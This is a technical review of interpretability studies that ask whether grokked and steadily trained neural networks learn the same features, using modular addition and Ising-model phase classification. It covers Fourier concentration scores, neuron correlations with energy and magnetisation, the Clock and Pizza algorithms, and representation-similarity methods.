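To compare grokked and steadily trained networks, Manning-Coe and colleagues use a score that Gromov had introduced for this task, the inverse participation ratio or IPR. It measures how far a neuron's weights concentrate on a few waves. The first step is a Fourier transform, which rewrites the neuron's list of weights as a sum of waves. If W̃_νj is the size of wave ν in neuron j, then

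IPR(j) = Σ_ν |W̃_νj|⁴ / (Σ_ν |W̃_νj|²)²

Each component's share is its squared size divided by the sum of all the squared sizes, and the IPR is the sum of the squared shares. A neuron with all its weight on one component has an IPR of 1. If its weight is split evenly between two components, the IPR is ¼ + ¼ = ½, and if it is spread evenly over 113 components, the IPR is 1/113, or about 0.009. Random weights are never spread quite evenly, so their IPR is higher, about 0.02 to 0.03 in the networks of *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*.

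Stray components lower the IPR quickly. If a neuron has 80% of its weight on two equal components and the other 20% spread evenly over fifty more, its IPR is 2 × 0.4² + 50 × 0.004² ≈ 0.32. This is well below ½, although most of the neuron's weight still forms a clean wave.

The score that a perfect single-frequency neuron should get depends on how one sets up the transform. In a basis of real sines and cosines, a wave with phase φ splits in two:

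cos(ωa + φ) = cos φ cos(ωa) − sin φ sin(ωa)

In a real Fourier transform, a neuron whose weights form a single wave with phase φ has shares cos²φ and sin²φ of its power in the cosine and sine terms, so its inverse participation ratio (IPR) is cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ. The IPR is therefore ½ at 45°, 0.625 at 30° and 1 at 0°, even though the neuron is equally pure at each phase. The average over random phases is ¾. The standard complex transform removes this dependence on phase because it always divides a real wave equally between frequencies k and P − k, which gives an IPR of ½. The score also depends on whether it covers the weights for input a alone or for a and b together. If the two sets of weights are transformed separately but scored together, a neuron that responds equally to both inputs gets half the score. Depending on these choices, a single-frequency neuron can score anywhere from ¼ to 1.

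An IPR near ½ is therefore a less exact sign of purity than it looks. Comparisons between networks measured in the same way are more reliable. If phases are random, they shift the average over 512 neurons by only about 0.01, so phase could create a larger difference between networks only if training in one of them favoured particular phases.

### Grokked and steadily trained networks compared

At Manning-Coe and colleagues' standard settings, the mean IPR is 0.43 in the grokked network and 0.53 in the steadily trained one. Heatmaps of the transformed weights show that each neuron in both networks mainly responds to the sine and cosine of one frequency. Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that both networks learn Fourier features.

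It is reasonable to conclude that both networks learn the same kind of feature. Both scores are more than ten times what unstructured weights would give, and the difference between them is small by comparison. Both networks also get every unseen sum right, so the periodic structure occurs in networks that have learned to add.

The average IPR is 0.10 lower in the grokked network (0.43 versus 0.53). If each neuron has one main frequency and its remaining weight is spread thinly, the IPR is roughly proportional to the square of the main frequency's share. That share in the grokked network would then be √(0.43/0.53), or about 90%, of the share in the steadily trained network. The lower average could also arise if most grokked neurons were tuned as cleanly as those in the steadily trained network and a minority were not tuned to any frequency.

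The gap in IPR is not a general feature of grokking. When Manning-Coe and colleagues raised the batch size from 64 to 200, they found no significant difference in IPR between the two kinds of network. The most prunable networks, which come from steady training, have much lower IPRs than either kind. Some of the gap may reflect timing. Gromov found that IPR rose fastest after test accuracy reached 100%, and a network that generalises later in a run of fixed length has less time left for its IPR to rise.

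Singh and colleagues compared transformers that grok at very different speeds. They trained four versions on addition modulo 113, one without layer normalisation and three with it before the attention layer, before the feedforward layer that follows, or before both. Normalising only the feedforward layer's input gave the fastest generalisation, followed by normalising both inputs. Normalising only the attention layer's input was only slightly faster than no normalisation.

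Singh and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the transformers' embeddings and compared the variance between frequencies with the variance within each frequency. A ratio above 1 indicates clear periodic structure. Averaged over five seeds, the ratio rose above 1 in all four versions, so even the slowest to generalise learned periodic embeddings. The versions passed 1 in roughly the order in which they generalised.

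The four versions differ in architecture, so they are not matched as Manning-Coe and colleagues' networks are. A fifth version, with normalisation only on the two attention inputs that decide where the network attends, had not generalised after 10,000 epochs, so normalisation could not be placed freely. Networks with periodic embeddings may also use different algorithms, since the "clock" and "pizza" methods both start from one.

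### From periodic weights to a periodic computation

The IPR measures concentration, so two networks can have the same IPR without sharing any frequencies. For example, a network with all its neurons on frequencies 14, 35 and 41 can have the same score as one with all its neurons on 2, 9 and 19. Networks that use nearly all the frequencies must share most of them, but their strongest frequencies still vary. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, the strongest frequencies of one-hidden-layer networks had almost no overlap between seeds.

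A rising IPR is also poor evidence that a network is learning to add. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tests the IPR as an early warning of grokking, using an alarm that goes off when the IPR climbs more than three standard deviations above its average over an initial stretch of training. When that stretch was 5,000 steps, the alarm went off before generalisation in all 15 grokked one-hidden-layer networks and all 14 grokked transformers. But it also went off in all seven transformers that memorised their data without grokking and all five networks trained on random labels.

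This weakens Manning-Coe and colleagues' inference less than it might seem to, because they rely on the final IPR, which is far above that of random weights. The alarm responds to change, and even a tiny rise can trigger it when the initial scores barely vary. Training networks on random labels at the same settings and measuring their final IPR would show how much of the original networks' final IPR comes from learning the task.

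A larger gap in the evidence is that a network might have periodic weights but get many sums right in some other way. Researchers test for this by ablation, removing a component and measuring how much worse the network does.

Nanda and colleagues split their transformer's outputs into waves of different frequencies and deleted the frequencies one at a time. Deleting any of the five main frequencies raised the loss significantly, and deleting any other did no harm. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been noise. They found the same pattern in networks trained from four more random seeds, though the main frequencies were different. Deleting the main frequencies in these networks raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.7 of a uniform guess. Deleting all the others reduced the loss to less than a third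 of its original value.

Their networks trained on different shares of the data allow a rough comparison of grokking and steady learning that goes beyond the weights. The transformers grokked on 30 to 50% of all pairs and generalised at once on 60% or more. The table gives one network for each share, with the percentage of the variation in its outputs that waves at its main frequencies can explain:

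| Share of pairs in training | Generalisation | Main frequencies | Outputs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Delayed | 17, 43, 49, 55 | 94.9% |
| 50% | Delayed | 2, 17, 31, 41, 44 | 91.2% |
| 60% | Immediate | 2, 23, 34, 51 | 96.4% |
| 70% | Immediate | 14, 15, 26 | 99.0% |
| 80% | Immediate | 38, 41 | 63.9% |
| 90% | Immediate | 3, 26, 34, 43 | 98.6% |

Most of the networks that generalised at once fit the formula slightly better than the ones that grokked. The exception is the network trained on 80% of the pairs, where two frequencies leave over a third of the variation unexplained even though its test accuracy is above 99.95%. Each network uses a different set of frequencies, but so do networks that grokked with the same settings and different seeds, so the differences may not come from delayed generalisation.

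A network can also rely mostly on periodic waves when its embedding weights are not concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained two networks with dropout, randomly switching off half the neurons at each training step, and both reached a loss below 0.00000001. On a concentration scale from 0 (perfectly even across frequencies) to nearly 1 (all on one frequency), their embeddings scored about 0.25, while most of the networks in the table scored above 0.7. Waves at the two networks' main frequencies still explained 86 to 89% of their outputs.

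Frequency ablations would be a valuable addition to Manning-Coe and colleagues' comparison, but copying Nanda and colleagues' version would not be enough. That version keeps only the parts of the outputs that are waves in a + b at the frequencies the network uses, which is a demanding test when the network uses five frequencies out of 56. But any function of a + b modulo P is a sum of such waves, even if a lookup table produced it. When a network uses nearly all the frequencies, the test therefore removes almost nothing that a perfect adder would need, whatever its method.

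For such networks the ablation has to act on the hidden neurons. In their transformer, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each used a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%. In Manning-Coe and colleagues' networks, one could replace each neuron's weights with the single wave that fits them best and measure the loss again. If both networks still added correctly, the grokked network's lower IPR would reflect harmless noise around the same features. If only the grokked network failed, it would rely on something in its weights that the steadily trained network doesn't need.

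## Features learned for classifying magnetic states

In the Ising task, a network classifies snapshots of a magnet as coming from the ordered or the disordered phase. A snapshot's energy and magnetisation summarise it well, so Manning-Coe and colleagues can check which of the two a network computes. They conclude that grokked and steadily trained networks both learn the energy. This is a fair description of most of their networks, but in three of the grokked ones some neurons track the magnetisation instead.

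### Energy and magnetisation

Each cell of the 16 × 16 grid holds a spin σ, which is +1 if it points up and −1 if it points down. The magnetisation M is the sum of all the spins. The energy is

E = −Σ σ_i σ_j

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring cells. A matching pair adds −1 to the energy and a mismatched pair adds +1. The grid wraps round, so cells on the right edge are neighbours of those on the left edge, and likewise for top and bottom. That gives 512 pairs, and a snapshot with d mismatched pairs has an energy of −512 + 2d.

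At temperature T, the probability of a snapshot is proportional to e^(−E/T), so low temperatures strongly favour snapshots with few mismatched pairs. At high temperatures energy matters less, and most snapshots look random because most possible arrangements do. An infinite grid changes between the two phases at a critical temperature of 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.27. Manning-Coe and colleagues label each snapshot by whether they simulated it below or above that temperature.

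Three snapshots show how the two quantities differ:

| Snapshot | Mismatched pairs | Energy | Magnetisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spins up | 0 | −512 | 256 |
| Eight rows up, eight rows down | 32 | −448 | 0 |
| Random spins | about 256 | about 0 | about 0 |

The banded snapshot has 32 mismatched pairs because the grid wraps round, so the bands meet at two boundaries of 16 pairs each. It is nearly as orderly as the first snapshot and has nearly the same energy, but it has the same magnetisation as random spins. A network that relied only on magnetisation would classify it as disordered. So would a network that relied only on the absolute magnetisation |M|, which treats "all up" and "all down" as equally ordered.

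### Why the set-up favours energy

Manning-Coe and colleagues wanted a task with one dominant feature, so they included banded snapshots in the training data. The bands come from their simulation of the magnet, which starts with random spins and tries flipping one spin at a time. Patches of matching spins grow and sometimes join into a band that wraps around the grid. Bands are slow to disappear because flipping a spin on a straight boundary raises the energy by 4. At the lowest temperature in the data, about 1.27, the simulation accepts such a flip only 4% of the time.

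Bands are common in simulations of this kind. In *Freezing into Stripe States in Two-Dimensional Ferromagnets and Crossing Probabilities in Critical Percolation*, Barros, Krapivsky and Redner (2009) calculated that a square grid with wrap-around edges has a probability of about 0.34 of freezing into bands when it is suddenly cooled to zero temperature. Above zero temperature the bands eventually dissolve, so Manning-Coe and colleagues stop the simulation after a fixed number of steps, while some bands remain.

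The idea of using banded snapshots comes from *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks* (Suchsland and Wessel, 2018). A small fully connected network trained without them learned the magnetisation and reached 98% accuracy on a 32 × 32 grid, but it misclassified all the low-temperature banded snapshots. A convolutional network trained with them reached 99%. Some of its filters averaged nearby spins and others detected boundaries between up and down regions, so it used both magnetisation and energy. It separated the phases at an energy of about −1.4 per spin. That would be about −360 on a 16 × 16 grid, so the banded snapshot in the table is well within the ordered side.

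Manning-Coe and colleagues say that "a few" of the training snapshots were not fully equilibrated but don't give a number, so it isn't clear how strongly the banded snapshots push their networks towards using energy. If six of the 300 were banded, a network using magnetisation alone would get 2% of its training data wrong, and it could fix those errors by memorising six answers.

The choice of a convolutional network may matter more. Its small filters can detect mismatched neighbours, since with ReLU neurons

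ReLU(σ_i − σ_j) + ReLU(σ_j − σ_i)

is 2 for a mismatched pair and 0 for a matching one. Adding this up over the grid gives the energy, apart from a constant. Kashiwa, Kikuchi and Tomiya (2018), in *Phase transition encoded in neural network*, trained two kinds of network to tell which of 20 temperatures a 16 × 16 snapshot came from. The hidden units of a fully connected network followed the magnetisation, and it was right 16.8% of the time. Those of a convolutional network followed the energy, and it was right 35.9% of the time, not far from the theoretical limit of 40.1%. Suchsland and Wessel's convolutional network also behaved much like a simple energy threshold when they left the banded snapshots out.

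### What the neurons track

To find out what a network has learned, Manning-Coe and colleagues record each neuron's pre-activation, the weighted sum of its inputs before the ReLU. They correlate this pre-activation with E, M and |M| across the test snapshots. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the pre-activation is a linear function of the quantity. The sign matters little, because the next layer can reverse it with a negative weight.

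They find no apparent information about energy or absolute magnetisation in the first convolutional layer, but this would be true of any network, trained or not. A first-layer pre-activation is a weighted sum of spins plus a constant, so flipping every spin in a snapshot reverses the sign of the sum but leaves energy and absolute magnetisation unchanged. If a snapshot and its flipped version are equally likely, as they are in this simulation, the pre-activation has zero correlation with either quantity. Of the three quantities, only raw magnetisation can correlate with the pre-activation.

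Correlations with energy and absolute magnetisation appear in the second convolutional layer, after the first set of ReLUs. In the fully connected layer that follows, the typical correlation, ignoring its sign, is around 0.99 with energy and 0.9 with absolute magnetisation.

A neuron that computed only the energy would also have a high correlation with absolute magnetisation, because most snapshots with low energy are strongly magnetised. The correlation of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the neurons compute absolute magnetisation as well. For one neuron to have correlations of 0.99 with energy and 0.9 with absolute magnetisation, the correlation between the two quantities must be between about 0.83 and 0.95. A neuron that computed only absolute magnetisation would have a correlation of at most about 0.95 with energy, so it could not reach the observed 0.99.

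However, a neuron could have the reported correlations and still use both energy and absolute magnetisation. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.85, ignoring the sign. With both on the same scale, a neuron that gives energy three quarters of the weight and absolute magnetisation one quarter would have correlations of 0.99 with energy and 0.91 with absolute magnetisation, almost exactly what Manning-Coe and colleagues found. So these networks clearly rely mainly on energy, but they may use the same sort of mixture as Suchsland and Wessel's.

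### Grokked networks that also track magnetisation

The main text of the paper states that every neuron in the final layer is perfectly correlated or anti-correlated with energy, whether the network grokked or learned steadily. The per-seed results in the appendix are less uniform. In the steadily trained networks, almost all neurons in the fully connected layer follow energy closely. In three of the grokking seeds, a significant number correlate with raw magnetisation instead, although energy is still the best match for most neurons in the last two hidden layers.

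A caption in the appendix appears to contradict this. It describes learning the magnetisation as the dominant behaviour in the grokked networks, then adds that some seeds learn the magnetisation. The second statement makes sense as an exception only if the first "magnetization" should read "energy", which would match the text. Another caption in the same appendix mentions magnetisation when discussing modular addition, which doesn't involve any, so the contradiction is probably a slip.

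The appendix reports ten seeds and the main text reports five, so the exceptions are either three in ten or three in five. One of the three may be the seed that never groks at high multipliers, which would make it a failed run rather than an example of what grokking produces.

There are at least two possible reasons for neurons to track raw magnetisation. They may be doing useful work. *Machine learning phases of matter* (2016) describes a network with three hidden neurons whose inputs became roughly linear in M during training. Raw magnetisation can't separate the phases with a single straight-line rule, because an ordered magnet may point either way. But one neuron can respond to "mostly up" and another to "mostly down", and

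ReLU(M) + ReLU(−M) = |M|

which does separate them, except for banded snapshots. In that case, the three grokked networks would have a second working feature that the steadily trained ones lack.

The neurons may also be left over from the enlarged starting weights, if training never fully removed the random responses those weights produced. The features would then be the same, apart from some added noise. Deleting the neurons that track magnetisation would help show which explanation is right, since accuracy should fall only if the network uses them.

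### How far the features are the same

As with the periodic weights in modular addition, finding a quantity in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using such evidence to form hypotheses, then testing them by intervening on the network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in vision transformers that count objects, the count could be read accurately from certain parts of the final layer, yet swapping in activity from another image there did not change the answer. The same kind of swap in the middle layers did change the answer, although little information about the count could be read there. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary linear readouts, even when fitted to every possible input, could recover a quantity from a small transformer along directions that the network did not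 use.

This is less of a problem for the steadily trained Ising networks. Their output depends only on the 100 neurons in the last hidden layer, so if nearly all of these follow the energy, there is little else for the output to depend on. It could still depend on another quantity, though. Suppose X is unrelated to energy but has the same spread. Two neurons that computed E + 0.1X and E − 0.1X would each have a correlation of 0.995 with energy, yet subtracting the second from the first would leave 0.2X. The evidence is less complete for the three unusual grokked networks, because their output could depend on energy, magnetisation or both.

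Banded snapshots would be a good test of whether a network uses energy or magnetisation, since they have low energy and almost no magnetisation. A network that uses energy should classify them as ordered, and one that uses magnetisation should classify them as disordered. Manning-Coe and colleagues have the data for this, but they report accuracy only over all test snapshots. Reporting accuracy on banded snapshots separately for each grokked and steadily trained network would be more informative than another correlation.

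In *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, Wetzel and Scherzer (2017) limited what the network could compute. When it could process spins only one at a time before averaging over the grid, its output followed the absolute magnetisation, with a validation loss of 0.19. When it could process neighbouring pairs, its output followed the energy and the loss fell almost to zero. The first network could not have computed the energy, so its architecture rules out energy as an explanation for its output.

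The correlation method also considers only three candidates. A network that measured how uniform each small patch is would probably correlate strongly with energy as well. Energy and patch uniformity can differ on artificial snapshots. If we tile the grid with 2 × 2 blocks that alternate between up and down like a chessboard, half of the neighbouring pairs match and the energy is zero, as for random spins, but every block is uniform.

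Hutchison and Yevick (2025), in *Grokking in the Ising Model*, provide some independent evidence about grokking in this setting. They trained a fully connected network to sort 8 × 8 snapshots into four ranges of energy. With starting weights at seven times their normal scale, the network grokked, and its hidden activity separated into clusters that matched the four ranges. With normal starting weights, it did not grok. They did not compare the features of the two kinds of network, and because the labels were ranges of energy, they largely determined what the network would learn.

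Manning-Coe and colleagues' design has the same limitation, to a lesser extent. The banded snapshots and the convolutional filters both favour energy, so the two kinds of network were likely to learn the same main feature however they were trained. The results support the claim that grokked and steadily trained networks share their main feature, but leave open whether they share all their features. A more revealing test would use data on which energy and magnetisation work equally well, and check whether changing the starting weights changes which one the network learns.

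### The MNIST comparison

Manning-Coe and colleagues have also announced a third comparison, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The abstract of a 2025 conference talk, *Same features, different encodings*, lists it alongside the Ising task and modular addition. The abstract reports that grokked and steadily trained networks learned the same features in all three tasks, but that the efficiency of their encodings could differ by up to a factor of ten. It doesn't describe the MNIST features, explain how the networks were compared or give any result for MNIST alone. Their paper, submitted in February 2025, and the slides they presented that March cover only the other two tasks.

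The details matter more for MNIST than for magnets, because there is no short list of quantities like energy and magnetisation that a digit classifier should compute. Chou and colleagues also found that a network trained on MNIST with enlarged starting weights developed worse features during its plateau. A well-matched comparison would be more likely to show a difference on MNIST than on the Ising task.

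## What counts as the same feature or computation

Two networks can both use periodic waves to give the same answer to every sum modulo 113, but use different frequencies, combine the waves differently and have quite different weights. Whether they count as the same depends on what we compare. The table lists six levels of comparison, with addition as the example.

| Level | Two networks match if they have | How to test it | What the test can miss |
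|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The same answers or probabilities | Accuracy, loss | Everything inside the network |
| Feature family | The same kind of feature, such as periodic waves | Correlations, probes, IPR | Whether the network uses the feature |
| Particular features | The same frequencies | Fourier spectra | How the network combines them |
| Geometry | The same arrangement of hidden activity, apart from rotation | Principal components, fitted rotations, similarity scores | How later layers use the arrangement |
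| Algorithm | The same steps from input to answer | Interventions with predicted results | Other algorithms that predict the same results |
| Weights | The same weights, apart from the order of neurons | Distance between weights, loss barriers | Similar computations in different weights |

The levels can't all be ranked from loosest to strictest, because two networks could run the same algorithm at different frequencies, or different algorithms at the same frequencies. Matching weights would guarantee a match at every other level, but even two ordinary training runs rarely end with the same weights.

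Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, show how little it takes to change where a network ends up. They partly train a network, copy it, alter one copy slightly and then train both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, altering a single weight reliably made the copies diverge. Later on, it took a much larger change. One of their measures of divergence is the loss barrier. They blend the two final sets of weights, w and w′, in every proportion t and record the largest value of

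L(tw + (1 − t)w′) − tL(w) − (1 − t)L(w′)

where L is the training loss. A barrier of zero means that the loss along the way never rises above a straight line between its two end values. Because swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function, Kwok and colleagues also measure the barrier after matching up the neurons.

They studied image and language models, not networks trained on addition. Still, a weight multiplier changes every starting weight, so a grokked and a steadily trained network would probably end with different weights even if the delay in generalization itself had no effect. A difference in weights would be meaningful only if it exceeded the difference between two runs with the same multiplier.

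### Clock and Pizza

The algorithm is closer to what most people mean by "the same computation". Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two algorithms in networks trained to add modulo 59. The Clock is the angle-adding method that Nanda and colleagues had found. The Pizza places the numbers on the same circle but works with the midpoint between a and b:

1. Place a and b on the circle at the angles ωa and ωb.
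2. Average the two points. The midpoint is cos(ω(a − b)/2) × (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle, which gives ω(a + b), and compare the result with the angle of each candidate answer c.

All the midpoints for a given answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The region closest to that line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name.

The two algorithms need different operations. The Clock has to multiply signals that depend on a by signals that depend on b. The Pizza only has to add them and take absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t for every angle t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The algorithms also produce different outputs for a candidate c:

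Clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza's output depend on how far apart a and b are. For example, 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 both equal 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, the midpoint of 1 and 1 is the point for 1, on the edge of the circle at 51.4°. The midpoint of 3 and 6 is at 231.4°, only 0.22 from the centre. Doubling either angle leads to 102.9°, the angle for 2, so both sums give the right answer. But the Clock's output for that answer is 1 for both sums, while the Pizza's is 1 for 1 + 1 and 0.22 for 3 + 6. At frequencies 2 and 3, the Pizza's output for 3 + 6 is 0.90 and 0.62, so a network with several frequencies can compensate for a weak output at one of them.

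Zhong and colleagues compared two small transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with attention held constant. Attention moves information between positions. Ordinary attention depends on the inputs, so it can multiply signals, while constant attention can only add them. The researchers then simplified each network's embedding to one circle at a time. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula explained 75%. With a single circle, this network's accuracy was 32.8% and fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention had no such weak spots and reached 100% accuracy with three circles.

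This is better evidence about an algorithm than a Fourier spectrum, because it changes the network and checks for a predicted pattern of errors. Zhong and colleagues also introduced a score, distance irrelevance, to sort many networks automatically. The score is the average spread of the correct-answer outputs among sums with the same a − b, divided by their spread over all sums. A low score means that a − b largely determines the output, as in the Pizza algorithm. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

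Networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Many networks fitted neither description well. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings made of clean circles, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that small changes in hyperparameters or starting weights can lead a network to a different algorithm. If so, multiplying the starting weights by a constant could also change the algorithm, and a grokked network and a steadily trained one could both have periodic neurons but add in different ways. Their main experiments raise this possibility but don't test it, because they varied attention, width and depth, not the scale of the starting weights.

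### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues reply that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which can split a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, suppose the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13, so the answer is between 0 and 90. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the two remainders identify the answer.

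This doesn't work for 113, which is prime. The approximate version replaces the exact lists with groups of numbers at which a wave has similar values. At frequency 14, adding 8 to a number moves it almost exactly one full turn around a circle, since 14 × 8 is 112. So 0, 8 and 16 are neighbours on that circle, and a neuron that responds most strongly to 0 also responds strongly to 8 and 16. At frequency 35, neighbours are 42 apart. These groups are loose, because each wave is positive for 57 of the 113 numbers, but only the right answer is at the peak of every wave.

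Two results support this account. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the activity of individual neurons with fitted waves, the networks remained accurate across a wide range of architectures and training settings. Networks trained modulo 66, which is not prime, also favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66. For example, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it groups numbers exactly by their remainder when divided by 6.

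The account covers more networks because it is less specific about each one. As McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, the proof that neurons respond to these groups applies to any neuron whose weights form a wave. Two networks with periodic neurons therefore fit the description almost automatically, so showing that grokked and steadily trained networks both fit it would add little to what we already know from their IPRs. The description also calls for only a few frequencies, whereas Manning-Coe and colleagues' networks probably use most of the 56 available.

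McCracken and colleagues think that much of the dispute comes from comparing networks at different levels of abstraction. This seems right, since two networks can both intersect groups of candidate answers even if only one of them has outputs that depend on a − b.

### Discs and tori

A second reply challenges the evidence for two algorithms more directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, group the neurons in the first layer after the embedding (and attention, where there is any) by frequency and study the shape of each group's activity. They assume that each neuron's total input has the form

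cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂)

and prove that the shape depends on whether the two phases match. If φ₁ = φ₂ = φ in every neuron, the input becomes

(cos ωa + cos ωb) cos φ − (sin ωa + sin ωb) sin φ

When the phases match, the activity depends on a and b only through cos ωa + cos ωb and sin ωa + sin ωb. These are the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle, and over all pairs of a and b they fill a disc. If the phases don't match, the activity depends on four numbers, cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb. These give two separate positions on a circle, and over all pairs they trace out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

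The theorem assumes that each neuron has a single frequency, that φ₁ and φ₂ follow the same distribution, and that the phases vary continuously between neurons instead of taking a few fixed values. Under the theorem, any phase mismatch, however small, counts as a torus, although in practice there is a smooth range between the disc and the torus. If the phases differ by δ, a fraction sin²(δ/2) of the neuron's variation lies outside the disc's two dimensions, which is less than 1% at 10° and half at 90°.

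The shape affects how well a group of neurons can add. With equal phases the input is also

2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) × cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)

so every neuron in the group responds weakly when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. This is the Pizza's weakness. When the phases vary separately, different neurons respond best to different values of a − b, and the group as a whole responds about equally to all pairs.

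Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked for these shapes in four kinds of network trained modulo 59: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, networks that add the two embeddings together, and networks that place them side by side. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most. In the examples with attention or added embeddings, two directions explained more than 99% of a group's variation, as a disc requires. With side-by-side embeddings, four directions explained about 25% each, as a torus with unrelated phases requires. The examples included a Clock and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, and both had discs. They also counted loops and enclosed spaces in the activity, over 100 seeds at each depth, and got mostly the same result for the first layer.

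They conclude that the Clock doesn't occur naturally in practice. The theorem alone can't establish this, because it assumes a form that excludes the wave in a + b that a Clock's neurons would receive. The measurements are better evidence, but they also show differences between the two kinds of transformer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each kind and compared where their neurons responded most strongly, using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. Constant and ordinary attention were 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the side-by-side networks. Zhong and colleagues had used a measure of whether the output is equally sensitive to both embeddings to detect the Clock, and on that measure the two kinds of attention were 0.77 apart. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also received a wave in a + b on top of the expected form. The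 two kinds of transformer therefore share their main first-layer geometry, and the sharp division into Clocks and Pizzas looks overstated, but their outputs still depend on the embeddings in measurably different ways.

Manning-Coe and colleagues' addition networks have separate weights for a and b, so they should form tori. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, a grokked network with the same kind of input had phase differences spread almost evenly around the circle. Networks can probably form tori without delayed generalisation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of all pairs, and their networks with side-by-side inputs still formed tori. Nanda and colleagues' transformers generalised at once when trained on that share. Nobody has compared the phases in a matched pair of grokked and steadily trained networks.

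### Similarity after a rotation

Discs and tori describe one frequency at a time. One can also compare the entire hidden layers of two networks, allowing for the fact that each may store the same information along different directions.

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* transplants activity between grokked networks with 128 hidden neurons, trained from different seeds. It takes one network's hidden activity, rotates it to match another's as closely as possible, and passes the result to the second network's output weights. It fits the rotation on the training sums and tests it on unseen ones. Accuracy was 95.8% with the rotation and 1.0%, which is chance level, without it.

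A rotation of 128 neurons has 8,128 adjustable numbers, but the controls rule out this flexibility as the explanation for the result. The same procedure gave 0.6% for an untrained network, 0.7% for one trained on random labels and 1.4% for one that had grokked multiplication. The grokked addition networks therefore share something specific to addition, even though their strongest frequencies barely overlap.

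The grokked networks are not rotated copies of one another, however. Linear CKA, a similarity score that ignores rotation, would be 1 for rotated copies. It averaged 0.096 between grokked networks, which is lower than the 0.142 between two untrained networks. This is probably because CKA gives most weight to the most active directions, and networks trained from different seeds concentrate their activity in different frequencies. The transplant can succeed despite large distortions because it only requires the right answer to have the highest output. Whether these networks appear unrelated or nearly identical therefore depends on whether a study reports only CKA or only transplants.

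Some similarity scores are also too easy to satisfy. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for a small subspace of a network's activity that is enough for the task on its own and whose removal reduces performance to near chance. In three transformers that predicted the next state of a random four-state process, these "cores" were three-dimensional and almost perpendicular to one another. Yet their canonical correlation, a score that allows for stretching as well as rotation, was about 0.99. If a core responds only to the current state, it consists of four points, and stretching, rotating and shifting can turn almost any four points in three dimensions into any other four. The high score therefore shows little more than that each core distinguishes the four states.

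Schiffman's results for addition reveal more about the computation. In three transformers trained modulo 53, he fitted a linear map to what happens inside the core when the input increases by 1. After grokking, the map was a set of rotations in all three networks, although the frequencies differed. Because the method doesn't assume rotations in advance, it would be a good way to compare networks that might have found different algorithms.

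Networks can also reach the same result through opposite changes in geometry. Chou and colleagues group hidden activity by the right answer and measure how easily straight boundaries can separate the groups. During grokking, the groups became easier to separate in both transformers and multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks without attention. In the perceptrons, the centres of the groups came to point in more similar directions, while the groups spread out in less similar directions. In the transformers, the centres came to point in less similar directions and the groups spread out in more similar ones. Chou and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a similar spread makes the groups easier or harder to separate, so their figures are better evidence that the architectures differ than of why they differ. These measures don't require guessing the features, so they could also help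 with tasks such as MNIST.

### What the grokked and steadily trained networks have in common

For addition, Manning-Coe and colleagues give evidence that the networks learn the same family of features. This evidence doesn't show whether they use the same frequencies, or align their phases and combine their waves in the same way. In the Ising task, the correlations give more specific evidence for most networks, because energy is a particular quantity and not just a type of feature.

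The next step would be to compare frequencies, which needs only the Fourier transforms already used to compute the IPR. To be meaningful, any difference would have to be larger than the usual variation between seeds.

A transplant would test the geometry as well:

1. Train several seeds at a multiplier that causes grokking and several at one that doesn't.
2. Choose two networks and find the rotation and overall rescaling that best line up their hidden activity on the training sums.
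3. Pass the rotated activity for unseen sums to the second network's output weights, and record the accuracy.
4. Do this for pairs of grokked networks, pairs of steadily trained networks and mixed pairs, in both directions.

If mixed pairs did as well as pairs of the same kind, the two kinds of network would share a representation as much as two seeds of one kind do. If they did worse, the multiplier would have changed the representation in a way the IPR can't detect. Networks trained on random labels would be an essential control, since a rotation of 512 neurons has 130,816 adjustable numbers.

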